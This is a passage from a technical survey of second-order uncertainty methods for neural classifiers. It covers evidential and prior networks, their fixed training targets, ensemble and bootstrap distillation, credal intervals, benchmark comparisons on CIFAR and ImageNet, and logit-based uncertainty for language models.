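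The formal theorem covers two kinds of loss. The first is continuous and is always lower for a report with a higher mean probability for the observed class. The second is sometimes lower for a flatter report, even though that report gives the observed class a lower mean probability, and it must also meet a technical condition. Bengs and colleagues associate the first kind with distributions that tend to be too narrow and the second with ones that tend to be too flat.

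The theorem as stated in January 2023 is too strong, because it excludes even rules that are proper but not strictly proper. With two classes, the squared error of the mean prediction satisfies the conditions of the first case, but honest reports still minimise it, tied with every other report that has the same mean. This does not affect the conclusion about strict propriety, which is the one that matters here, because a network cannot learn how wide its distribution should be from a loss that allows such ties.

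### The same target for a hundred examples or a million

Most of these methods add a penalty that keeps the distribution from collapsing. Shen and colleagues derived what the network learns with this penalty. They also proved that the reverse-KL prior network, belief matching and the posterior network have equivalent losses on familiar data.

Let q be the network's distribution over the class probabilities μ at some input, and let pₖ be the true probability of class k there. The loss averages −ln μᵧ over q and adds λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. Averaged over the labels that occur at this input, it is

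−Σₖ pₖ ∫ q(μ) ln μₖ dμ + λ ∫ q(μ) ln q(μ) dμ + constant

Writing ν for 1/λ, we can put both terms under one logarithm:

λ ∫ q(μ) ln [q(μ) / ∏ₖ μₖ^(νpₖ)] dμ + constant

The product in the denominator is the density of a Dirichlet with parameters 1 + νpₖ, apart from a constant factor. The loss therefore equals

λ KL[q ‖ Dir(1 + νp)] + constant

and is lowest when q is exactly Dir(1 + νp). The class probabilities come from the data, but the designer sets ν. The number of training examples does not appear.

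Suppose the true class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With ν = 100, the target is Dir(71, 21, 11), which is also the posterior of a Bayesian who started from a flat prior and saw 100 labels in these proportions. The first column of the table can therefore be read as either ν or the number of labels the Bayesian has seen. Entropies and mutual information are in nats.

| ν, or labels counted | Distribution | Standard deviation for class one | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
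|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Dir(8,3,2) | 0.130 | 0.854 | 0.071 |
| 100 | Dir(71,21,11) | 0.045 | 0.810 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | Dir(7001,2001,1001) | 0.005 | 0.802 | 0.0001 |

The Bayesian's standard deviation shrinks as labels accumulate, and after a million labels it is below 0.0005. For a network trained with ν = 100, the standard deviation stays at the value in the table's second row, whether the network has seen a hundred such examples or a million. More data makes the network's estimate of the class probabilities more accurate but does not narrow the distribution around that estimate.

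The choice of ν also affects the expected entropy, which measures data uncertainty. The entropy of the true class probabilities is 0.802 nats and should not depend on training choices, but the expected entropy is 0.854 nats with ν = 10 and 0.810 nats with ν = 100, because a smaller ν leaves the target closer to the flat distribution.

The theorem assumes that the network can reach the best output at every input and is trained on the true class proportions. With a finite sample, the same algebra applies to the sample proportions. If 65 of 100 labels are class one, 25 are class two and 10 are class three, the target is Dir(66,26,11), which has the same precision of 103. A version of the theorem also covers other outputs, including regression prior networks. For the squared-error evidential classifier, the target is again fixed but is not a Dirichlet.

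Shen and colleagues confirmed the prediction with real networks. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose, but average mutual information on the test set hardly changed. Changing λ altered the measured data uncertainty, although the data were the same.

An obvious fix is to make ν grow with the dataset. Bengs and colleagues considered this in 2022 and objected that someone outside the network would still control its uncertainty. It is also hard to choose the right ν. Setting ν to the number of tosses gives the Bayesian answer for repeated tosses of one coin, but setting it to 50,000 for a set of 50,000 photographs would treat them all as labelled examples of the same scene. The right value would be the number of examples that are informative about the particular input, which is what a measure of epistemic uncertainty is supposed to estimate.

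### An error in the 2022 proofs

Bengs and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion in 2022, but part of their argument was wrong. They set two minimum requirements for a second-order loss. The expected uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and with unlimited data the distribution should converge to a single point at the true class probabilities. According to their first theorem, the distribution collapses to a point immediately if the loss has no penalty. According to the other two, which cover penalised losses, the distribution never converges to the truth if λ is too large, and it collapses to a point at every sample size if λ is too small.

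Shen and colleagues found that the proofs of the last two theorems set the entropy of a point to zero. Continuous distributions require differential entropy, which is ln w for a uniform distribution over an interval of width w and goes to minus infinity as the interval shrinks to a point. A loss that penalizes low entropy is therefore infinite at a point for any positive λ, so the distribution cannot collapse completely, however small λ is. With λ = 0.00001, for example, the target for a fair coin is Beta(50001,50001), which is very narrow but not a point.

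The theorem about a small λ is therefore false as stated. The one about a large λ becomes stronger, because the fixed target shows that the distribution does not converge to a point for any positive λ. The theorem about losses without a penalty still holds.

A distribution concentrated at one point on a discrete grid has zero entropy, and Bengs and colleagues used a grid of 1,000 cells in their simulations. Those simulations also seem to conflict with the fixed target. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 8.2 bits after 100 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000. These values match a calculation that applies the penalty once to the whole dataset, like a Bayesian prior. The training losses apply it once per example, so its influence does not fade as the data grow, as the 2022 paper explains.

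It also describes a consequence that remains after the correction. With λ = 1, the target for a fair coin is Beta(1.5,1.5), which is almost flat even if the network has been trained on enough tosses to establish that the coin is fair. The loss does little to favour a concentrated distribution, because predictions close to one half all do about equally well on a fair coin. Someone who took the flat distribution as a measure of the network's knowledge would wrongly conclude that it had learned very little.

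### Retraining as a yardstick

The Bayesian count is one standard for how wide the distribution should be. Jürgens and colleagues proposed another, the reference distribution, which needs no prior. It is the distribution of predictions for one input that would result from drawing many training sets of the same size from the same source and training an ordinary classifier on each. A second-order network's output should ideally be close to this distribution.

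If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, estimates of that probability from repeated sets of 100 tosses have a standard deviation of 0.046. With 10,000 tosses per set, it is 0.0046. The Bayesian answer is close to this in both cases, so by either standard the width should shrink as data accumulate.

Real applications have only one training set, so Jürgens and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with two classes. The training inputs were numbers between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class varied smoothly between 0.5 and 0.9. They trained small networks on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and estimated the reference distribution from 100 freshly drawn training sets. They compared it with the output of second-order networks for inputs from 0 to 1, where the upper half of that range contained no training data.

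Without a penalty, the networks that averaged the loss over their distribution had very narrow confidence bands, as the theory predicts. Their concentration parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data. When the average was inside the loss, 40 networks trained on the same 1,000 examples ended up with very different parameters depending on their random starting values. A penalty made both kinds of training more stable, but the bands still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no data. Varying λ between 0.001 and 0.5 made little difference to this mismatch.

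Jürgens and colleagues describe λ as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples. Their theorem about penalised losses is fairly weak, since they prove only that some λ gives the wrong distribution at some input. The fixed target is a stronger reason for the mismatch, because it has the same precision at every familiar input, while retrained networks would vary more at an input with five similar training examples than at one with five thousand. A designer could choose ν to match one of these inputs, but not both.

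The reference distribution depends on the network architecture and training procedure, and Jürgens and colleagues do not present it as the true epistemic uncertainty. It also misses any systematic error that all the retrained networks share.

### Precision as an energy score

If the width of the distribution on familiar inputs means so little, it may seem surprising that these networks can detect unfamiliar ones. Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing them with energy-based detection, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020 for ordinary classifiers. The energy of an input is

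E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where the zₖ are the classifier's logits. In one version, training combines ordinary cross-entropy with a term that pushes the energy below a threshold a on familiar inputs and above a higher threshold b on outliers:

τ × [average of max(0, E − a)² on familiar inputs + average of max(0, b − E)² on outliers]

The weight τ sets how much this term counts. In a prior network with αₖ = exp(zₖ), the sum in the energy formula is the precision α₀, so E = −ln α₀. Ranking inputs from lowest to highest energy therefore ranks them from highest to lowest precision. The Dirichlet loss also makes the mean prediction match the class probabilities, as cross-entropy does, and pushes the precision towards about ν on familiar inputs and K, the number of classes, on outliers. These precisions correspond to energy thresholds of a = −ln ν and b = −ln K. With three classes and ν = 100, the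 thresholds are −4.6 and −1.1.

On this reading, ν is a margin between two groups of inputs. This fits the earlier finding that reducing λ, and so increasing ν, kept improving detection on CIFAR-10. If ν were a number of observations, it would have a correct value, and exaggerating it a hundredfold should do harm, but a wider margin can make a detector better. The reading also explains why methods without outliers have no guarantee, because nothing in their loss raises the energy on unfamiliar inputs.

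Shen and colleagues tested whether the Dirichlet loss matters by replacing it with the squared difference between ln αₖ and the logarithm of its target. On two-dimensional data from three clusters, the two losses produced uncertainty maps that looked similar. They concluded that the choice of loss has little effect and that density models and outlier training matter more.

The test is less general than this suggests because the classes hardly overlapped, with cluster centres at least seven standard deviations apart. When classes overlap, the two losses have different optimal outputs. For class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and ν = 100, the optimal output under the replacement loss is about Dir(25.3, 2.5, 1.6), which has a precision of 29 instead of 103 and gives class one a mean probability of 0.86. The Dirichlet loss is therefore useful when familiar inputs are ambiguous, even if the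 precision is not a count of observations.

### A ranking without a scale

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this criticism. Jürgens and colleagues themselves note that OOD detection and active learning need only relative uncertainty: the less familiar of two inputs should get the higher score. They suggest that this explains the good results on such tasks, and that the scores may estimate how densely the training data cover a region of the network's features, but they call for more research before drawing that conclusion.

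Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026), in *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, rely on this defence. Their model predicts clicks on search results by multiplying the probability that a user looks at a given position in the list by the probability that the item there is attractive. It outputs a beta distribution for each of these two probabilities. They show that concentrating every beta distribution on a single point maximises the likelihood of the observed clicks, so their method has the flaw that the theorists described. They cite the argument by Meinert and colleagues that evidential learning is a useful heuristic, and discuss adding an entropy term, a common way to keep the distributions from collapsing. In their experiments, the model still captured uncertainty on items it had not seen in training.

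The defence holds for a network that sends its most uncertain 5% of cases to a doctor, because multiplying all the evidence by ten would usually change the ranking very little. It fails when the distribution is used to describe the class probabilities themselves. For the target Dir(71,21,11), a 95% interval for the probability of class one runs from about 0.60 to 0.78. A doctor might use this interval to decide whether a treatment is worth its risks or whether to pay for more data. But the interval would be just as wide after a million examples, when the probability is known to within about 0.001.

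### Epistemic calibration

A separate response is to test the second-order distributions against outcomes. An ordinary classifier is calibrated if events it gives a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, June 2026) proposes a stricter condition for two-class problems, called epistemic calibration. Among all inputs that get the same second-order distribution, the frequency of the positive class must equal that distribution's mean.

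Suppose a network outputs Beta(7,3) for half of its inputs and Beta(700,300) for the other half. Both distributions have a mean of 0.7. If the positive class occurs 60% of the time in the first group and 80% in the second, its overall frequency is 70%, and the network passes the ordinary test. It fails the stricter test because its mean prediction is wrong in both groups. The stricter test can reveal that predictions with a wide distribution are systematically too confident.

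Hoarau also states the condition in terms of variance. If f is the actual frequency in a group, the average squared distance between f and a probability drawn from the network's distribution must equal the distribution's variance. For any distribution,

average of (φ − f)² = variance + (mean − f)²

where φ is the drawn probability. With Beta(7,3) and a frequency of 60%, the variance is 0.019 and the left-hand side is 0.029, so the test detects an error of 0.01. Hoarau turns this comparison into a metric, the expected epistemic calibration error, and proves that it converges to the true error as data accumulate. The metric differed substantially between methods that had similar predictive performance.

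However, the variance appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, leaving only the squared error of the mean. Labels can therefore reveal a wrong mean within a group of similar outputs, but they cannot show whether the variance is the right size. If the frequency is 70% in both groups, the network passes, and it would still pass if it multiplied all its evidence by a hundred. Hoarau proves a related result, that the spread of an epistemically calibrated network contains no information about the label beyond what the mean provides. This is consistent with the fact that no second-order rule can be strictly proper.

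### Possibility instead of probability

In *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (May 2026, accepted at ICML), Ni, Houssineau and colleagues try to give the training target a better foundation. They use possibility theory, which assigns each option a value between 0 and 1 and requires the highest value to be 1. A value of 1 means that nothing in the available information counts against the option. To represent complete ignorance, the theory assigns every option a value of 1, which a probability distribution cannot do because its probabilities must sum to 1.

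Their method, called DAPPr, starts from the parameters of an ordinary network. The parameters that fit the training data best have a possibility of 1, and the possibility of any others is

exp(−(their training loss − lowest training loss))

A prediction for an input then has the possibility of the best-fitting parameters that produce it, so it depends on how much worse the network would have to fit the training data to make that prediction. If a flexible network could predict anything at an unfamiliar input without fitting the training data worse, every prediction there would have a possibility of 1. This definition needs neither an outlier set nor a hand-picked ν, and it depends on the training data, as epistemic uncertainty should.

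The network learns to approximate this target with a Dirichlet possibility function, which has the same kind of parameters as a Dirichlet distribution:

α₀^α₀ ∏ₖ (pₖ/αₖ)^αₖ

The possibility of p equals 1 when p is the mean, αₖ/α₀, and falls as p moves away from it. For equal class probabilities, the possibility is 0.05 with parameters of 7, 2 and 1, and about 10⁻¹³ with parameters of 70, 20 and 10.

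Computing the target exactly would require retraining the network for every possible prediction. Ni and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the network is flexible enough to change its prediction for one training example without affecting the others. The possibility of a prediction at that example is then the probability that the prediction gives to the correct label. This assumption lets training use little compute, but it discards information about how many similar examples support the prediction.

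The resulting loss does not settle how much evidence the network should output. It measures how far the network's possibility function rises above the target, so a function that is too narrow costs nothing. The pseudocode in the paper implies that the main term for a label y is

G(α₀) − G(αᵧ), where G(a) = a ln a − (a − 1) ln(a − 1)

This is almost the same as the logarithmic loss averaged over a Dirichlet, and without a penalty the Dirichlet collapses to a point. For parameters of 10, 1 and 1 with class one correct, both losses are 0.191, and for 100, 1 and 1 both are 0.020. A penalty on the squared parameters of the wrong classes, whose weight the designer chooses, limits the evidence for ambiguous inputs. For an input that always has the same label, only the end of training limits the evidence for the correct class.

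Ni and colleagues report that DAPPr matches or beats other second-order methods on tasks including image classification with rare classes, detection of shifted data and uncertainty in language models. These results support using it to rank inputs. The possibilistic target could also make the amount of evidence meaningful, but only with an approximation that accounts for how the training examples support one another.

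## Learning the distribution from many models, and how the methods compare

Most training inputs have only one label, so the labels don't determine how wide a second-order distribution should be. Distillation estimates the width by training many classifiers on the same task and comparing their predictions. A student network is then trained to output, for each input, a Dirichlet distribution that fits the classifiers' predicted class probabilities. The precision depends on how much the classifiers disagree, so the designer doesn't have to choose it.

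### Five models and two photographs

Suppose five classifiers sort photographs into cats and dogs. The table shows their predictions for two photographs and the beta distribution fitted to each set of five predictions by maximum likelihood.

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" from each model | Mean | Best fit | Standard deviation | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, but of a familiar kind | 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52, 0.55 | 0.5 | Beta(107.5, 107.5) | 0.03 | 0.002 |
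| Unfamiliar | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | Beta(1.24, 1.24) | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both sets are symmetric around one half, so the two parameters are equal. Their common value a solves

ψ(a) − ψ(2a) = average of ½ [ln p + ln(1 − p)]

where p runs over the five predictions. Ordinary distillation trains a student on the mean prediction alone. That student would output 0.5 for both photographs and lose the difference between them.

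Another option is to skip the student and fit a Dirichlet directly to the models' predictions at each input. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* matches the mean and variance of the predictions, then optionally runs 20 steps of maximum likelihood. In the example, matching the mean and variance gives about Beta(107, 107) and Beta(1.06, 1.06), so the extra steps would change little. But every model still has to run for every prediction.

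### Ensemble distribution distillation

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained a student on the predictions of an ensemble. The student has the same form as a prior network, with αₖ = exp(zₖ), and its loss is

L = −average of ln Dir(πₘ; α(x))

where πₘ is the vector of class probabilities from model m, and the average covers all models and all training inputs.

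This is equivalent to minimising the forward KL divergence, which made prior networks concentrate probability in the corners when similar inputs had different labels. That problem is less severe here because the targets are the models' predictions instead of labels. If a photograph is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, good models all predict about 50% for each, so the targets form one cluster in the middle instead of one in each corner.

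Training can still be difficult at the start because the ensemble's predictions on training images are often close to a corner of the simplex, where an untrained student's Dirichlet has almost no density. Malinin and colleagues therefore divide the logits of both the ensemble and the student by a temperature, which they lower to 1 as training progresses. For example, logits of 6 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.8% at a temperature of 1, but 65% at a temperature of 10.

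A very large number of classes causes further convergence problems, which *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addresses with a different training target. According to *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025), this method first builds one "proxy" Dirichlet from the ensemble's predictions, then trains the student towards it with the reverse KL divergence.

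Malinin and colleagues report that on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the student came close to the ensemble's accuracy and detected errors and OOD images better than an ordinary network or an ordinary distilled one.

### A student trained only on familiar inputs

In the procedure Malinin and colleagues describe, the student trains on the same inputs as the ensemble. An ensemble can detect OOD inputs because its members disagree on them, but they rarely disagree on the training inputs. If all the training inputs resemble the blurred photograph in the table, the student learns to output narrow distributions, because it is never trained on a wide target such as Beta(1.24, 1.24). Its output on unfamiliar inputs again depends on how it extrapolates.

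The problem also occurs, in a milder form, on familiar inputs. Large networks often fit their training images almost perfectly, so they probably disagree less on those images than on new ones of the same kind. The student may then learn distributions that are too narrow for the new images.

Adding unlabelled images from other sources should help, because the ensemble can supply a target for any image. An image on which the models agree would get a narrow target, whereas the designer of a prior network has to give every outlier image a flat one. However, the student would also copy the models when they are all confidently wrong.

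### Dropout and bootstrap teachers

Distilled dropout takes less compute because it trains only two networks, a teacher and a student fitted to the teacher's Monte Carlo dropout predictions. However, all the samples come from variations of a single solution.

Shen and colleagues proposed bootstrap distillation, in which each teacher trains on a different random subset of the data. The spread of the teachers' predictions then shows how much they depend on which examples were in the training set. This is a practical approximation to the reference distribution of Jürgens and colleagues, who imagined drawing a new training set for every model. It may also reduce the problem with memorised images, because each image is new to the teachers whose subsets leave it out.

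In their experiments, the student's average mutual information on test images fell towards zero as the training set grew, whereas networks trained on labels with a fixed λ had shown almost no change. This is the clearest evidence that distillation can make the width of the distribution depend on the amount of data.

Most of the computation is in training. With M teachers, ensemble or bootstrap distillation requires training M + 1 networks, although only the student runs at prediction time. Shen and colleagues tried 5 to 100 bootstrap teachers and found that using more improved OOD detection, especially on CIFAR-100. In the *probly* experiments, training took about 3 hours for a single ImageNet model and about 25 hours for ensemble-based ones.

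### Intervals instead of a Dirichlet

In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) object that there are no correct Dirichlet distributions to train on. They instead train the student to predict an interval for each class, running from the lowest to the highest probability that any ensemble member gives that class. The set of all probability vectors within these intervals is called a credal set. For K classes, the student has 2K + 1 outputs: a single probability for each class, the length of each interval, and one number, shared by all classes, that sets where each probability lies within its interval.

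Epistemic uncertainty is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in the set. In the cat and dog example, the interval for the blurred photograph is 0.45 to 0.55, which gives an uncertainty of 0.005 nats. For the unfamiliar photograph, it is 0.1 to 0.9, which gives 0.37 nats. The intervals depend only on the most extreme models, so one badly trained model can widen them a lot.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10, using photos of house numbers and corrupted images as OOD data. They report that the method's uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of several baselines, including ensembles and Dirichlet distillation.

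### Random prior functions

*Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues, 2020) measures how unfamiliar an input is without comparing several classifiers. It starts with a network whose weights are random and never change, then trains a second network to match the first one's outputs on the training inputs, without labels. The second network's error on a new input is the measure of uncertainty.

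Suppose the fixed network outputs 0.80 for a familiar photograph and the trained one outputs 0.78, a squared error of 0.0004. For an unfamiliar photograph, the outputs might be −0.60 and 0.40, a squared error of 1, because the trained network never learned to match the fixed one on photographs like that.

The "prior networks" in the paper's title are these fixed random networks. They are unrelated to the prior networks of Malinin and Gales. The name "random prior functions" avoids the confusion.

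Ciosek and colleagues prove that the estimates are conservative, meaning that they never fall below the uncertainty of a hypothetical Bayesian learner, and that they shrink to zero as data accumulate. A Gaussian process shows why the first result is plausible. If the fixed function is a random draw from the process, the best imitation is the posterior mean given the function's values at the training inputs. Its expected squared error at a new input equals the posterior variance, and any other imitation has a larger expected error. In the earlier Gaussian process example with one observation, the smallest possible expected squared error is therefore 0.63 at a distance of one length scale from the observation.

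This argument averages over many random functions, so a single pair of networks can have a small error by luck. The Bayesian learner's uncertainty also depends on its prior. If the random networks barely respond to whatever makes a photograph unusual, the error on it will still be small. Ciosek and colleagues nevertheless report that their method outperformed deep ensembles in tests of calibration and OOD detection on images.

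### Epinets

Osband and colleagues proposed the epinet, a small network attached to an ordinary classifier. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) describes a version that takes the classifier's last features and a vector of random noise, and adds its output to the classifier's logits. A frozen random copy of the epinet acts as the prior (also called a "prior network"). Repeating the prediction with different noise vectors gives a set of predictions, whose mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty. Only the small network has to run again for each noise vector, so this should take much less compute than an ensemble.

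### Results on CIFAR in 2024

Shen and colleagues compared distillation with methods that train on labels. The table gives percentages. For OOD detection, they are the AUROC of mutual information, averaged over SVHN, Fashion-MNIST, TinyImageNet and corrupted images. For error detection, they are the AUROC of the largest class probability for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. Fisher-EDL is an evidential network whose squared-error loss accounts for the Fisher information of its output distribution.

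| Method | OOD detection, CIFAR-10 | Error detection, CIFAR-10 | Error detection, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior network, reverse KL | 76.0 | 86.6 | 81.8 | 57.9 |
| Posterior network | 91.8 | 89.2 | 82.6 | 58.0 |
| Belief matching | 94.3 | 90.0 | 82.6 | 54.3 |
| Evidential network | 92.9 | 89.7 | 84.9 | 62.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 89.9 | 90.4 | 86.1 | 55.9 |
| Distilled dropout | 87.8 | 89.3 | 84.4 | 61.0 |
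| Distilled ensemble | 93.3 | 89.6 | 85.3 | 65.0 |
| Distilled bootstrap | 94.9 | 90.2 | 85.7 | 65.4 |

Bootstrap distillation detected OOD inputs best on CIFAR-10, but it was only half a point ahead of belief matching, which trains a single network. Its lead was larger on CIFAR-100. With TinyImageNet as the OOD set, the distilled ensemble's mutual information had an AUROC of 76.6%, compared with 71.4% for belief matching. Differential entropy from the same ensemble reached 83.2%, so the choice of score mattered more than the choice between some methods.

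Fisher-EDL was the best at detecting errors on both datasets, although it was below average at OOD detection. Its lead on CIFAR-100 is hard to interpret because it misclassified 44% of the images, compared with 35% for bootstrap distillation. The two networks therefore had different errors to detect, and some of Fisher-EDL's extra errors may have been easy to detect. A user who wants as many correct answers as possible would probably still prefer the more accurate network.

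The comparison includes neither an ordinary classifier nor the ensemble before distillation, so it cannot show how much a second-order output improves on softmax or how much of the ensemble's performance the student loses.

### ImageNet in 2026

The benchmark in *probly* fills part of this gap. It covers 23 methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but none is a distilled network or a prior network trained with outliers. The ImageNet networks are ResNet-50s, and each result is an average over three runs.

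In selective prediction, the network rejects the inputs it is least certain about, and the score is its accuracy on the remaining inputs, averaged over rejection rates from zero to nearly one. The OOD columns give AUROC. The near-OOD images resemble ImageNet photographs but show other classes, and the far-OOD sets contain textures and wildlife photographs. The credal wrapper is the ensemble method that Wang and colleagues distil. Temperature scaling divides an ordinary network's logits by one fitted constant. All values are percentages.

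| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.7 | 77.7 | 77.9 | 91.2 |
| Temperature scaling | 91.4 | 78.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 77.3 | 78.0 | 89.4 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 78.3 | 82.0 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 93.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 | 95.2 |
| Evidential network | 90.7 | 73.5 | 74.3 | 89.0 |
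| Posterior network | 87.9 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 88.7 |

The evidential and posterior networks did worse than an ordinary network in every column. On ImageNet, the posterior network was barely better than guessing at OOD detection, perhaps because it needs a separate density for each of the 1,000 classes. These results are strong evidence against using either method as a default for image classification. Other training settings might narrow the gap, though. The ImageNet networks started from pretrained weights and trained for only 20 more epochs, which may suit some losses better than others.

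The natural posterior network had an AUROC of only 22.0% on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Shen and colleagues had found similarly low values in 2024, so a mistake in a single training run is a less likely explanation.

Which method is best depends on the task. The ensemble was the best at selective prediction, but the credal wrapper was better at OOD detection. Temperature scaling improved OOD detection on ImageNet but made selective prediction worse.

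The formula for uncertainty can matter as much as the method. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the ensemble's mutual information reached an AUROC of 90.1%. A score based on disagreement about the most likely class reached only 79.9%, because it is zero whenever all members choose the same class. Changing the formula made little difference for selective prediction.

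### Choosing examples to label

*probly* also tests active learning. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy, averaged over the labelling rounds, was 79.4% with randomly chosen examples and 81.5% with examples for which its two most likely classes had similar probabilities. The deep ensemble reached 84.3%, but ensembles matched the ordinary network's 81.5% even with randomly chosen examples, so much of their advantage came from better predictions.

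The evidential network averaged 62.2% accuracy, far below random selection with an ordinary network. On a table of letter measurements with 26 classes, it averaged 17.7%, compared with 93.4% for random selection. A gap that large suggests the evidential network failed to learn the task, so its accuracy is little help in judging whether its uncertainty picked useful examples.

### Calibration is a separate test

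A method can be well calibrated without ranking unfamiliar inputs correctly. Ray compared several methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18 networks. The OOD column gives the AUROC averaged over house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. All values are percentages.

| Method | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 87.1 | 2.2 | 86.7 |
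| Temperature scaling | 87.1 | 1.5 | 86.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.0 | 3.5 | 87.3 |
| Ensemble of five | 95.3 | 2.1 | 88.3 |
| Evidential network | 82.0 | 19.4 | 85.8 |
| Epinet | 89.0 | 1.8 | 87.5 |

The evidential network's calibration error was about nine times the ordinary network's, but its OOD detection was only one point worse. On random noise, it scored 93.7% and the ensemble scored 89.3%. Dropout was better than the ordinary network at OOD detection but worse at calibration.

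The small differences are not reliable, because Ray trained each of these methods only once. The ordinary network's accuracy of 87.1% is also suspiciously low compared with the ensemble's 95.3%. Averaging five such networks would not normally add eight points, so the ordinary network's training may have stopped too early. A detector that needs no second-order distribution did better than every method in the table, with an average AUROC of 89.7%. It measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images.

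In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) found even clearer evidence that good calibration does not ensure higher uncertainty far from the training data. They tested six methods on three artificial two-class datasets: two kinds of ensemble, an evidential network, Monte Carlo dropout and two statistical models that are not neural networks. All six were reasonably well calibrated, but none of the neural methods was consistently more uncertain on data far from the training set. Grefsrud and colleagues caution against generalising beyond these datasets.

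They also explain why the two goals can conflict when data are scarce. Suppose the only example observed in some region belongs to class one. The observed frequency, 100%, is an unbiased estimate, meaning it would be correct on average over repeated samples, but it expresses complete certainty after one observation. Starting from a flat prior gives two thirds, which is biased towards one half but much more cautious. With thousands of examples, the two estimates are nearly the same. Standard calibration tests consist mostly of inputs from regions with many examples, so a network can pass them and still be badly overconfident where it had almost no training data.

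## Language models, reward models and inputs chosen to mislead

Some AI alignment researchers want uncertainty estimates for learned models of human values, which are networks that rate how good a situation is. These estimates would show which situations to ask people about next and which lie outside what the model has learned. They would also help with the optimizer's curse, in which a system that picks the highest-rated of many options tends to pick one that is overrated. Lowering ratings that are more uncertain can offset this. When there are many options to rate, each estimate must take little compute, which favours a single network with a second-order output over an ensemble. But so far, researchers have tested such networks mostly on small image datasets.

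The usual definitions of uncertainty also fit this problem poorly. Nobody has a set of correct ratings to train on, and retrained networks can agree and still be wrong if the training procedure they share conveys what people value badly.

### A letter shown to a digit classifier

The evidential digit classifier that Sensoy and colleagues trained in 2018 gave nearly equal probabilities to all ten digits when shown letters. This may be too much uncertainty, even though it looks like good OOD detection. A "B" looks far more like an 8 than a 2, and might even be a badly written 8, so a sensible classifier would give 8 a higher probability while still flagging the image as unfamiliar.

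A Dirichlet can represent this. The table compares three outputs for ten classes, with mutual information in nats.

| Output | Probability of 8 | Precision | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 8, with β = 100 | 92% | 110 | 0.03 |
| Nine units for 8, one for each other digit | 50% | 18 | 0.21 |
| Flat | 10% | 10 | 0.37 |

The middle output strongly favours 8, but its mutual information is about six times that for a familiar 8, so a detector could still flag it.

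The objection is therefore valid against the usual training, but not against second-order outputs in general. A prior network has a flat target for every outlier, so its training penalises favouring any class. An evidential network starts with one unit for each class, so two units of evidence for class 8 raise its probability only to 25%.

Leaning towards 8 when shown a "B" is useful if every input is certain to be a digit, because 8 is then the best guess. If letters can occur, no digit is right, and the warning that the input is unfamiliar matters more than the class probabilities. A model of human values is closer to the first case, since it has to rate unfamiliar situations too. It should give a new kind of fraud a low rating with wide error bars, rather than a neutral rating.

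### Reading logits as evidence

A language model is a classifier whose classes are tokens, the words and word pieces in its vocabulary. At each step it computes a logit for every token, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Low probabilities are hard to interpret because several continuations may be correct. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked LLaMA-2 to name a president. The most likely first name had a probability of only 0.377, although the model had several good answers.

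Their method, LogTokU, tries to separate knowing many answers from knowing none. It takes the K largest logits and uses them directly as Dirichlet parameters α₁, …, α_K, with sum α₀. No extra training is involved. A token's data uncertainty, AU, is the expected entropy of this Dirichlet. Its epistemic uncertainty, EU, is the vacuity of an evidential network, with the logits as evidence:

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

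If several logits are high, aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is high and epistemic uncertainty (EU) is low. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has learned more than one answer. If all the logits are low, both measures are high. A token's reliability is 1/(AU × EU), and a response's reliability is the average reliability of its least reliable tokens.

The test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common falsehoods. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Semantic entropy, included for comparison, measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ.

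| Model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2, 7B | 64.3 | 49.2 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA2, 13B | 72.5 | 53.7 | 79.8 |
| LLaMA2, 70B | 69.1 | 49.5 | 71.8 |
| LLaMA3, 3B | 68.6 | 57.3 | 71.0 |
| LLaMA3, 8B | 66.5 | 54.0 | 73.6 |
| LLaMA3, 70B | 64.0 | 62.9 | 69.7 |

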